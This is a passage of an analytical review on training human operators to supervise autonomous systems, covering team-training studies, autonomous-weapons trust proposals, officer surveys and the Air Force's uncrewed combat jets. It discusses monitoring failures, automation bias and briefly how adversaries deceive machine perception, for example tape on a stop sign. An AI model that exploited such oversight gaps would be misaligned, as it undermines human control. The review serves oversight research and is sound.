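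This is some of the best evidence that joint practice can help people deal with a failing machine. Perhaps teams that exchanged information earlier had more time to notice that the pilot was acting on wrong information. One slow reply does little to prepare people for a pilot that sends false reports, so the result also fits the life-support experiments, in which a general warning helped less than experience of a particular failure.

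This is still a single result from ten teams per group with three pilot failures each, and the researchers had not predicted its direction. Coordination-trained teams also photographed targets more efficiently, but that analysis treats every target as independent when the comparison is between 30 teams, a weakness it shares with the tunnel study. The participants were the pilot's colleagues and corrected it mainly by sending messages, whereas a supervisor may have to stop a machine. Johnson and colleagues counted the failures that teams overcame but not how often teams interfered when the pilot was right.

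*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 66 people each supervised two simulated ground vehicles while doing a distracting counting task. Some hazards needed no help, some made a vehicle slow down, and others made it stop and signal the supervisor to take over. The vehicles also marked objects of interest and sometimes chose the wrong ones without warning, so the supervisor had to check them.

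After a first run, an experimenter went through four events with each person and explained what they should have done. One group saw a replay that highlighted the hazards, the vehicle's state and the person's control inputs. Another watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third had only the spoken explanation. On a second run with a new map, all three groups improved by similar amounts, but the enhanced replay improved situation awareness more, especially among people who started with low scores.

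Every group had a review, so some or all of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt. The performance score combined time saved with correct decisions about objects, so taking over at a caution sign could improve it by saving a few seconds, even though the vehicle would have managed alone. The experiment included both silent errors and hazards that needed no help, so separate counts of missed errors and needless takeovers would have been more informative. Still, such a review requires few resources, and units could add one to exercises they already run.

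### Agents that adapt to unfamiliar partners

Long joint practice is expensive, and some of its value is lost when a crew member changes jobs. An alternative is to build machines that work well with people they have never met. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination, which *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability to collaborate with unfamiliar partners. An agent trained only with copies of itself can fail at this because the copies may settle on habits, such as always passing on the left, that a new partner does not share.

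The usual test is Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and can get in each other's way. Developers often train an agent with a wide range of simulated partners so that it learns to adjust to them. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) included deliberately imperfect partners. In one-minute games with 40 people, teams that included the resulting agents scored higher and had fewer physical conflicts than teams with agents trained by other methods. Human-agent teams still generally scored lower than teams made up only of agents, partly because people's experience with the game varied.

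Other agents try to work out a partner's strategy during play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested one called TALENTS in four-minute games, longer than usual, to give it time to adapt. An earlier paper on the same agent, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), found that another agent outperformed it in a kitchen where neither player can finish a dish alone. *NestRL* (2026) describes an agent trained for partners who are themselves adapting. Twenty-five people felt less time pressure with it than with another agent and rated it as more adaptive. Researchers have also begun to study teams larger than pairs. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes a human study with teams of three, and Abderezaei and colleagues tested teams of up to five software agents.

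Such a machine would clearly suit a military unit with frequent changes of personnel, because a new operator could work with it on the first day. But it would not necessarily be easier to supervise. A machine that adjusts to each partner may have no single normal way of behaving, which would make faults harder to recognise. One operator's account of its quirks might not apply when another operator uses it. Smooth cooperation from the start could also make people feel that they know the system well when they have not yet seen it fail.

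These studies mainly measure game scores, collisions and players' ratings. A player who notices that the agent is about to burn a dish may be able to do little except work around it. The agents probably reduce the need to practice coordination, but there is no evidence yet that they reduce the need to practice stopping a machine.

### From the 2022 review to recent studies

In 2022 the National Academies found that research on team training had dealt almost entirely with human teams. They judged that cross-training, perturbation training and procedural training needed to be retested with AI teammates. They called for training with both accurate and inaccurate AI to prepare teams for AI failures, and suggested that perturbation training might suit this purpose. They also wanted developers to reassess training as the AI changed, since a software update can make an operator's knowledge of the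 system outdated.

The review treated machines' poor grasp of natural language and their lack of basic teamwork concepts as major obstacles. Language models have since removed much of the first obstacle, and agents that infer a partner's strategy have begun to address part of the second. A machine that talks fluently can explain what it is doing, but its explanation may be wrong, so people still need to practise with inaccurate AI.

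Studies from 2025 and 2026 have added more capable partners, longer games, larger teams and better tools for reviewing a mission. *Out of sync* (2026) covers five weeks with an AI teammate, while most laboratory experiments last a single session. Samples are often small. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025) reviewed research published before 2024 in which people and machines adapt to each other, in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*. Many of the experiments had fewer than 50 participants, and some had fewer than ten. Performance and trust were common measures.

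Larger studies may not measure intervention either. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a one-day experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. Some employees learned to treat an AI assistant as a "thought partner", while others had standard technical training. The researchers measured the quality of documents, the employees' accounts of the experience and changes in their beliefs. These measures suit office work, but they don't show whether the training made anyone better at catching the assistant's errors.

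Training also cannot make up for a missing control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analysed 695 incidents in which AI agents failed their users. What people could see, stop or undo depended on the agent's set-up, not its model. Users often needed something between leaving the agent alone and switching it off, but few interfaces offered it. Joint training should therefore use the same set-up as the real work. Practising with the same model but different controls could teach an operator to rely on an option the real system lacks.

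### Good teammates and good supervisors

Research on teamwork can favour qualities that a supervisor should have only in moderation. Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, suggest selecting people for machine teams partly by personality. They argue that agreeable people may accept an AI's decisions without fully understanding them, and that a tendency to trust may help when the machine changes without warning. These tendencies could make cooperation easier, but in a supervisor they come close to automation bias.

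Their concern is reasonable, however. In their example, the driver of an automated car sees a truck swaying in the wind and takes over to change lanes, without noticing another obstacle that the car had allowed for. More patience would have prevented this dangerous intervention. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There’s no “I” in HAT*, give a more balanced list for machines with greater responsibility, including calibrated trust and a role for users in the machine's development. Both papers are conceptual, so neither tests whether people with these qualities intervene better.

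Cooperation and supervision overlap. An operator who can predict a machine well enough to work smoothly with it should also notice some departures from its normal behaviour, and Johnson and colleagues' result suggests that good communication can help when the machine fails. But the cross-training robot became more predictable by learning to do what its partner wanted, so the partner got little practice in judging unexpected actions, which may be mistakes or may be better than what the partner wanted.

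To test whether joint training improves intervention, researchers could have one group of operators practice with the actual system and another spend the same number of hours on a generic simulator. Both groups would then supervise the actual system through unannounced faults and harmless oddities, and the researchers would count missed faults and needless interventions separately. A second test months later would show whether any benefit lasted.

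Such an experiment would need more participants than most experiments so far. Suppose that joint practice cuts the share of operators who miss a particular fault from 40% to 20%. If each operator faced one such fault, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Rarer errors or a smaller benefit would require more people.

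## The proposal to train autonomous weapons with their units

In most of these experiments, people trained with their machine for a few hours at most. Heather Roff, who studies ethics and military technology, and the philosopher and psychologist David Danks have suggested much longer joint training, in which an autonomous weapon might go through boot camp with its unit. In *Trust but Verify* (2018), they argue that under current practice soldiers have no way to develop the kind of trust such a weapon requires.

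### Trust in equipment and trust in comrades

Soldiers trust a rifle or a truck because it is predictable and reliable in known conditions. They need to know what it will do, and the reasons for its behavior are purely mechanical. Roff and Danks call this kind of trust "thin trust" in slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*.

Thick trust is based on knowing why someone acts. Soldiers need to trust one another in this way because battlefields change quickly and training cannot cover every situation. For example, a soldier who knows that a comrade always puts the wounded first can predict what the comrade will do in a village that neither has seen before.

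The argument concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator, respond to changes in the situation, and plan beyond an immediate goal. Roff and Danks expected such weapons in the near future. Patriot does not plan this way, even in automatic mode.

Soldiers cannot fully place either kind of trust in such a weapon. It can do something new even in a familiar situation, so they cannot rely on it as they rely on a truck. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so they cannot work out its reasons as they would a comrade's. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing in advance how it will move or whom it will classify as hostile. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for near-future weapons, more autonomy means less trust.

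This conclusion is about whether soldiers have good reason to trust the machine. They may trust it without good reason, as Patriot crews did. The argument is also too strong if it requires soldiers to foresee every move. A supervisor may not know which way a robot will go through a building, but testers can establish that it stays inside. It is much harder to set reliable limits on whom the robot will treat as hostile, and the argument is convincing on that point.

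Soldiers may also learn more about a machine's reasons than the argument suggests. Danks says that trust in a new situation requires knowing what the system prioritises and which actions are available to it. An operator could learn this even though the machine has no desires. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust does not require transparency, because people trust one another without seeing how each other's minds work. But people can guess at one another's reasons by thinking of their own, and their own reasons are a much poorer guide to a neural network.

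Wood adds that a weapon designed to be cautious can look unreliable. A crew that judges a system by its successful strikes might override it when it holds fire because civilians are nearby. To distinguish this from a fault, the crew has to know when the system is designed to hold fire.

### What officers and cadets say they trust

American officers seem to become warier as weapons gain autonomy. For *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine scenarios in which US forces used a new AI technology in a hypothetical war with a near-peer adversary, then rated their trust in partnering with the technology from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, covering how US forces used it, what it achieved and who oversaw it.

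The officers' trust fell sharply when the machine carried out lethal operations autonomously. It rose when people supervised the machine and when the machine misidentified few targets. The officers also trusted machines more that limited civilian deaths, protected friendly forces, contributed to the mission and complied with international law. Weak oversight lowered trust even in scenarios where China or Russia was adopting similar technology.

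One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. At 95% precision, five of every 100 objects that a system identifies as targets are not targets. A crew cannot tell from that average when to suspect a mistake, so they would have to learn this through familiarity with the system.

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become US officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept misidentified targets, particularly when the machine contributed most to the mission.

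The comparisons between scenarios are fairly informative because each person rated several. The difference between officers and cadets is harder to interpret, since the groups differ in age, rank and experience. The war-college officers were also a convenience sample. Because everyone rated an imaginary machine, the survey cannot show whether training with a real one would raise trust or make that trust more accurate.

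Young military personnel do not always favour autonomous weapons, either. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy to test the assumption that military personnel favour such weapons more than civilians do. Most of the roughly 800 cadets were unwilling to deploy alongside them, according to Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020). Lushenko asked a different question, so the two surveys do not necessarily conflict.

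### Three routes to trust

Roff and Danks outline three changes and suggest that militaries may need all of them. They barely discuss what each change would teach an operator about when to step in, but the proposals imply some of it.

A specialist handler would look after a particular system, as a dog handler does a dog, and could learn the signs that come before its errors. The handler might do much of the intervening before the mission. Danks argues that an enemy will try to press any off button and that a weapon may be impossible to recall once it has started, so people need a real chance to approve or refuse its use in advance. The handler's most valuable skill may therefore be recognising conditions in which the machine should not be sent. However, the unit would lose this knowledge if the handler were wounded or posted elsewhere.

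Training the whole unit with the machine, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, would teach more soldiers how it behaves. Soldiers who have often seen a robot pause at a doorway and then continue would know not to interrupt it. They would also learn what it does when a plan changes, which a handler has no time to explain in a firefight.

Squad X, a DARPA programme, paired infantry squads with uncrewed air and ground vehicles. CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams* reports that one lesson from the programme's experiments in early 2019 was to include the AI in mission planning and rehearsal, so that soldiers could work out how far to trust it. The Government Executive article suggests letting soldiers train their robots in game environments, where a failure would harm nobody.

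Roff and Danks's remaining proposal is to change how militaries develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone understands them and their uses. Operators could then learn what the designers prioritised and which faults the testers found. Patriot crews lacked this kind of knowledge, although the Army had it. Wood suggests that future handlers attend the AI's training and try to trick or break it, because people who have made a system fail know its limits first-hand. Operators could also tell designers when a planned intervention is unrealistic, such as a veto that someone must give within ten seconds. However, only a few people can take part in development, so they would have to pass on what they learned to thousands of later users.

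### Dogs and their handlers

Wood supports the handler model by arguing that a well-trained, highly reliable dog can still do something its handler did not want. The handler does not need to know how the dog's brain works, but must know when it is safe to take off the leash. *The Robot Dogs of War* (Baker 2021) also compares autonomous weapons with military dogs, as well as with mercenaries.

Armies regulate the partnership between dog and handler rather than relying on affection alone. The U.S. Army regulation *Military Working Dog Program* (2007) made handlers responsible for the daily care of an assigned dog and for keeping up its skills. Dog and handler had to certify as a team at the start and again every year, with a check on training progress each quarter. Soldiers had to show that they could do their main military job in practice before becoming handlers, so they could not come straight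 from the school for that job.

Certifying the pair is probably the most useful part of this system to copy. Testing the operator and machine together can show whether the operator reads that particular machine correctly, not just whether they know the controls. But the regulation does not support everything Wood wants. It put the Air Force in charge of the initial training of dogs and handlers for all the services, and it did not require handlers to have been present from a dog's first lesson in order to work with it.

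Armies also give dogs new handlers, sometimes with little time to adjust. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018) report in *You Are Not My Handler!* that Belgian military teams count as fully operational after two weeks together. They tested the effect of a new handler on nine dogs that had spent three months learning to find tiger droppings. Each dog searched 144 samples with the woman who had trained it, and another 144 with an unfamiliar woman of similar experience. Sixteen samples in each set were tiger droppings. The unfamiliar handler had received written notes on each dog and practised with the dogs for about half an hour.

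The dogs found significantly fewer targets (p = 0.045) and spent more time distracted with the unfamiliar handler than with their trainer. Their detection rate improved over four sessions with their trainer, but not with the unfamiliar handler. Three dogs found no targets for her but scored 98% to 100% for ignoring the wrong samples, because a dog that rarely signals gives few false alarms. Anyone certifying a person and a machine together would likewise need to count both missed faults and needless interventions.

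The study involved only two handlers and no professional detection dogs. Its main result has no direct equivalent in software, which normally works for a stranger. The comparison with weapons depends on whether a familiar handler is better at judging the dog, and the experiment did not measure that.

In *Insights from the field*, detection-dog handlers say that a dog's signals can be subtle or ambiguous, so they rely on their experience with the particular animal. One handler contrasted dogs with guns, which fire the same way for anyone. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* notes that handlers can also unintentionally cue a dog to signal when it has found nothing. Similarly, a weapon that adapts to its operator might learn the operator's mistakes.

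Wood acknowledges that machines fail differently from dogs. A dog may misbehave out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of a programming error, electronic warfare or corrupted training data. Corrupted data may produce no visible sign, whereas people can often see that a dog is frightened. A networked system can also spread one fault across many vehicles.

Long acquaintance can give handlers the reliable gut feelings Wood hopes for only if the machine shows some sign before it errs and the handler later finds out what happened. Without those conditions, years with a system might make a handler more confident but no more accurate.

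Wood also wants the handler to be responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is for a dog. That would give the handler a strong reason to refuse an unsafe mission, but the refusal would only be effective if commanders accepted it. A handler without the authority to refuse could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Updates and losses

A dog will change little in the months after it passes its certification, whereas a weapon's software may change considerably. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, expects militaries to be able to "retrain" swarms of drones with a few keystrokes. Some systems also keep learning in service. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that such a system will learn differently in training and in operations. Operators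 therefore cannot practise with a stable example of how the system learns.

Militaries could switch off learning in the field and treat every significant update as a new pairing that requires practice and recertification. The weapon would still be autonomous in Roff and Danks's sense, because they distinguish the ability to plan from the ability to learn. Wood also proposes that handlers be present during repairs and have some say in retraining, so they would at least know that something had changed.

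This reply is reasonable, but recertification takes time. If an update counters a new form of jamming, a commander will not want to wait weeks to use it. A unit in a hurry could practise first in situations where the old and new versions behave differently, which helped people spot harmful updates in Solomon and colleagues' experiment.

The small, cheap attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine destroy themselves when they strike, so nobody can spend months getting to know one. Wood's answer is to pair handlers with a program instead of a vehicle. When a vehicle is lost, the program can move to a new one, and the handler's knowledge remains useful. This works best where software determines most of the weapon's behaviour, because a pilot who steers a drone by hand has less of a program to get to know.

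Shared software even gives machines an advantage over dogs, because units can pool what they learn. Suppose that a fault appears at random in one mission out of 1,000. A unit that flies 50 missions has a chance of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of meeting it. If 20 such units share their reports, the chance that at least one of them meets it is about 63%. The others can then practise dealing with a fault they have never seen. For this to work, the units have to run the same version and report failures honestly.

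Replacement drones also need similar hardware. Wood compares a Labrador with a crow, which are both intelligent and trainable but cannot do all the same jobs. Similarly, the same program might make new errors in a drone with a cheaper camera. An army that replaces its losses with whatever it can buy would need to check for such errors before assuming that its operators' knowledge still applies.

### Attachment and excessive trust

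By 2009, bomb-disposal soldiers had become attached to much simpler robots. Wood cites reports that one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, and that another had tears in his eyes when he asked a repair shop to put a robot called "Scooby-Doo" back together. Such attachment defeats much of the purpose of using these robots, which is to keep soldiers out of danger.

Excessive trust is a different problem from attachment. The soldier who ran through gunfire may have known very well how often the robot failed. An operator may also trust a machine too much to stop it without feeling any attachment to it. Roff acknowledges this risk, saying in Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* that the Patriot shootdowns highlight automation bias. The proposal should therefore not be read as a call for soldiers simply to trust machines more.

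Joint training could still have that effect, especially if soldiers learned to stop checking the machine over weeks of easy, low-stakes missions. Instructors would therefore have to stage failures, as in the life-support experiments. Wood's suggestion that handlers try to break the system serves the same purpose.

Wood's solution to attachment may make excessive trust worse. A soldier who is attached to a program rather than a vehicle has less reason to risk death for the vehicle, but the program also makes the judgments the soldier has to question. Handlers who helped train it may be reluctant to admit it is wrong. An independent evaluator could reduce this risk by choosing the faults for the team's certification without telling the handler.

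### Preparing for an enemy that adapts

No exercise can fully reproduce an enemy who studies the machine and looks for ways to deceive it. Danks says that every system has vulnerabilities and that an adversary will try hard to create situations that exploit them. For example, someone can make a self-driving car's software misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting pieces of tape on the sign, without breaking into the car's computer.

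Roff and Danks assume that training cannot cover every situation, so it would be inconsistent to expect joint training to do so. Joint training would have to teach operators something that remains useful when the enemy does something new. Danks observes that AI systems can be very reliable in one context but are often poor at recognising that the context has changed. Operators could take on that task by comparing the present situation with those in which the unit has seen the machine work, and holding the machine back when the differences seem important, even if its reported confidence is high.

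This rule would cause some needless interventions, because every battlefield is new in some respect. A good deception might also look familiar to the operators. Exercises with an opposing team free to attack the machine's sensors could help them learn which differences matter. The opposing team would find only some of the weaknesses, but unlike an instructor following a script, it would be looking for them.

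### UNIDIR and other military writers

Puscas's recommendations for UNIDIR overlap with Roff and Danks's but focus more on what individual operators need to know. She wants training to build accurate mental models instead of transferring habits from older systems. Operators should learn how much the system does on its own, how it changes between environments and where it is most vulnerable. The length of courses and the intervals between refreshers may also have to change. Experts Puscas consulted said that engineers tend to highlight where a system works best, which is an obstacle to this training. Bringing users into development would let them ask where it works less well.

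The UNIDIR report also predicts that people and AI systems will increasingly train together, which one expert likened to how surgical teams learn to coordinate closely. But it is more cautious about what training can achieve, because even well-selected and well-trained people make more errors the longer they supervise. Puscas suggests introducing autonomous functions gradually, so that operators stay involved and learn when to return to manual control. This would combine well with low-stakes missions, where soldiers could see how the machine fails at its current level of autonomy before their unit allowed it more.

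The language of teamwork is disputed. In 2019, a UN group of government experts agreed that policy on autonomous weapons should not treat them as if they were human. Puscas regards "teaming" as a metaphor that leaves legal responsibility with people. Wood wants handlers to see the system as a collaborator, whether or not it is one, because people who think of it as a tool may expect it to be more predictable than it is. Seeing it as a collaborator may encourage caution before a mission, but a supervisor must also be willing to stop it without worrying about the relationship.

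Other military writers agree that soldiers need more practice with these machines, but are less specific about how they should get it. Balis and O'Neill, in *Trust in AI*, call for more experimentation in training and exercises. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) finds that trust in such systems is underdeveloped in the armed forces and says that building it will take long-term engagement. Mayer emphasises that people must keep adjusting their trust as they work with a system.

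CSET warns that trust suited to one team may not carry over to new members or missions, which supports training each unit with its own system. It also found that only 18 of 789 US military research components on autonomy mentioned "trust". This count is a crude measure, since work on reliability can help soldiers judge a machine without mentioning trust, but it suggests that few projects studied trust directly.

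Governments have begun to discuss involving users early. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), a document from an international summit on military AI, recommends that relevant personnel take an active part in development and testing, and that both operators and the chain of command receive training. Commanders need that training because a handler may have to explain to them why a machine that worked the day before should be left behind.

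## Fighter pilots and their uncrewed wingmen, 2025 to 2026

US Air Force operators have begun working with autonomous combat jets years before the jets enter service, which partly provides the joint training that Roff and Danks wanted. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying uncrewed jets that will carry missiles alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026, it ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, whose prototypes carry the prefix Y. The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Most of the pilots who supervise these aircraft will not have helped develop them.

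### What the aircraft do and what people decide

*An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports from a panel discussion that programme officials divide the software into two parts, flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy is safety-critical and keeps the aircraft in the air. Mission autonomy carries out tactics, from holding a position to fighting.

Operators direct these jets without a stick and throttle. In an April 2026 exercise, they loaded a mission plan from a rugged laptop and told the YFQ-44A to start, and it taxied and took off by itself, according to Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril’s semiautonomous combat drone*. In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat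 Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

A fighter pilot gives orders through a tablet in the cockpit. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot controlling an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for a CCA, could order manoeuvres, move waypoints, set up a patrol and send the drone against simulated threats. The software worked out how to carry out each order.

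Only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. After that, the aircraft can run the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot has set, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Much like a Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode, the pilot can therefore intervene before the shot by withholding consent. It is less clear what a pilot can do once the sequence has begun.

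Fighter pilots are among several supervisors of the uncrewed aircraft. In the Air Force briefing slides *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, maintainers launch the aircraft, air traffic controllers guide it near the airfield and command centres track it worldwide. During the mission, control can pass between several fighters or other platforms. The E-7 radar aircraft is one candidate for this role, and the Air Force also wants portable ground stations, whose software is separate from the pilots' software. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* recommends control from the cockpit when a mission needs quick adjustments, and from command centres when it depends on concentrating many aircraft on one objective.

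Sharing the work this way divides familiarity with the machine among several people. A maintainer may see an aircraft behave oddly on the runway, but the pilot who takes over an hour later needs to know about that and about any instructions earlier controllers gave the aircraft. When Patriot batteries shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the tactical director's order had an unexpected effect because of earlier settings.

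### From a stand-in drone to Emerald Flag

The Air Force moved from stand-ins to real CCAs in about a year. Most of the events tested equipment, and participants mainly practised operating it.

| Date | Event | What it mainly tested | What people practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An F-22 pilot directs an MQ-20 in Nevada | Tablet, radios and data links | Giving orders in a mock mission |
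| April 2026 | Exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards, California | Deployment with little equipment | Launching, tasking, recovering and servicing |
| July 2026 | First live missile shot by a YFQ-44A | Link between aircraft and weapon | Little that the Air Force reported |
| Summer 2026 | Exercise at Creech, Nevada | Operating away from a test base | Refuelling, loading missiles, relaunching |
| August 2026 | Ground-station trial in Ohio | Portability and connection times | Setting up the equipment |
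| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | Control of a real CCA from a cockpit | Giving high-level orders to one aircraft |
| December 2026 | Emerald Flag, Florida | CCAs in a larger mixed force | Working with crewed fighters |

The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that develops tactics while the companies are still developing the aircraft, did much of this work. At Edwards, its members ran every sortie without handing the controls to an engineer or test pilot, its commander said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. An Anduril executive said a handful of maintainers needed only a couple of days' training to prepare the aircraft for its next flight. That is encouraging for maintenance, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long a pilot needs to learn to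 recognize when the aircraft is wrong.

At Creech, the unit loaded inert missiles and flew the YFQ-44A near crewed aircraft and in simulated scenarios, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The Air Force's independent testers watched and collected data. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that their commander said such exercises could inform fielding decisions much earlier than usual.

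Crewed fighters flew beside both types of CCA that summer but did not control them. The first fighter pilot to control one in flight did so from an F-22 in early October. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the pilot giving a single YFQ-44A high-level directives, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to UA.News' *F-22 pilot controlled YFQ-44A drone in flight*, the Air Force planned to use the data for software integration, further testing and new operating concepts. The flight therefore tested the drone at least as much as it gave the pilot practice.

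The Navy has trained pilots more directly, in a simulator. The journalist Zita Ballinger Fletcher reports that Navy F-35 pilots used touchscreen tablets to control several CCAs at once in the Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland. The pilots and their simulated wingmen fought together and struck targets with guided missiles. This let the pilots practice with a whole team months or years before they could do so in the air.

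By 3 December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown roughly 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Emerald Flag. The exercise usually concentrates on networks and on command and control (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, had said in September that Emerald Flag would be the first live test of the whole chain from order to simulated attack. He expected small steps like this to build "intangibles like trust", and thought lessons about these intangibles would be as valuable as finding out whether the radios and buttons worked.

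### Whether anyone has measured intervention

No published result from the programme appears to measure how well pilots intervene, though the Air Force may be keeping such data secret. The information it has released is about other things. In the Ohio trial, for instance, evaluators recorded the ground stations' weight and packed size, and how long they took to switch on, connect and send a command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer*.

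In C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall says that in simulated battles, pilots with CCAs were soundly beating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters. Even if this holds up, it measures what the extra aircraft add. A side with more missiles could win even if its pilots overrode the CCAs' good decisions and missed their bad ones. Similarly, the robots in the Brisbane tunnels found nearly as many objects without their expert operators.

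Pilots' changing preferences are also hard to interpret. Cantwell reports that they first wanted as much information and fine control as possible, but asked for less after many repetitions, especially in simulators. Perhaps they had learned which information mattered. But many uneventful repetitions, like those the safety driver in Tempe had, can also lead people to stop checking, and pilots who had stopped checking would ask for less information too.

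Simulator runs that mix unannounced faults with odd but correct behaviour could distinguish between these explanations. After each intervention, instructors could rerun the simulation without the override to see whether the pilot had helped.

The experimental unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, wants software that can explain after a flight what it did and why, in "pilot language" instead of engineering data. Outside partners are working on such tools. They would give pilots the feedback that novices in the tunnel study lacked, if the explanations match what the software did. A debrief should include the recorded sensor data and orders so that pilots can check the software's explanation against them.

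### The risk of drowning in data

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned a training and simulation conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey thought cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in general. For CCAs, he proposed an interface as intuitive as a phone's, which hides complexity behind a simple screen.

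The number of aircraft per pilot makes a large difference. The Air Force has not settled on one, but people have suggested ratios from three to eight. Suppose that each aircraft does something surprising once every ten minutes on average, at random, and that the pilot needs a full minute to judge it. The chance that at least one other aircraft does something surprising during that minute is

1 − e^(−0.1 × (n − 1)),

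where n is the number of aircraft. With three aircraft, this is about 18%. With eight, it is about 50%, and the pilot also has a fighter to fly. The October trial involved one CCA, so it could not test this.

Army helicopter crews face a similar difficulty. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Major General Cain Baker says that putting several tablets in a cockpit overloads pilots. He wants drones to share information with each other and avoid threats without consulting the cockpit each time, as scout helicopter crews once did, and he wants crews to know how the drones will react. These aims support each other because a pilot who can predict a drone's behavior doesn't need to watch it constantly.

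A simpler screen can also hide signs that something is wrong. If the tablet shows only that an aircraft is "on patrol", the pilot may not see it drifting towards a boundary until it crosses. As Cropsey says, pilots cannot examine every sensor reading in combat. But before designers decide which readings to hide, they need to know which ones experienced supervisors use to catch errors. Finding that out requires the kind of measurement that the programme has not published.

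### A familiar aircraft with unfamiliar software

The programme buys airframes, mission software and control devices separately, an approach the Air Force calls "software sold separately". In early 2026, the YFQ-42 flew with mission software from RTX Collins and the YFQ-44 with mission software from Shield AI. By June, six companies had contracts that let the Air Force license mission software from any of them over six years. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing to be the main supplier of mission software for the first batch of aircraft, and the Air Force plans to choose one by summer 2027.

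The pilot's tablet software can come from yet another company. Airforce Technology describes a test in which a pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet running Autonodyne software to command an MQ-20 in flight. Pilots had already used the same software in the F-22 and F-16. Two airframes and six software suppliers allow 12 combinations, not counting software versions or tablets, although the Air Force probably won't field them all.

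A pilot would notice a new tablet most easily, because the buttons would look different. A new airframe would probably fly differently, but the pilot could recognise it by name or shape. With new mission software, the pilot could see the same aircraft, tap the same order on the same tablet and get a different response. By Sawyer and colleagues' principles, habit is most likely to cause errors in this last case.

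All the software suppliers must follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a common standard that the government owns. It lets the Air Force put the best available program on any compliant aircraft (U.S. Air Force, *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture*, 2026). It could keep the list of orders stable for pilots, so that someone who can set up a patrol with one aircraft can do it with another, without having to learn new commands for every supplier. The standard should also help the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps reach their goal of passing control of drones to one another in flight.

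However, the standard covers only how the parts connect, so suppliers can write software that makes different decisions. Two programs could both accept an order to patrol an area, but one might follow the boundary while the other cuts a corner. A shared tablet would make the programs look more alike than they are. Boeing similarly presented MCAS on the 737 MAX as an extension of a familiar function, although nobody has shown that a CCA supplier has withheld anything.

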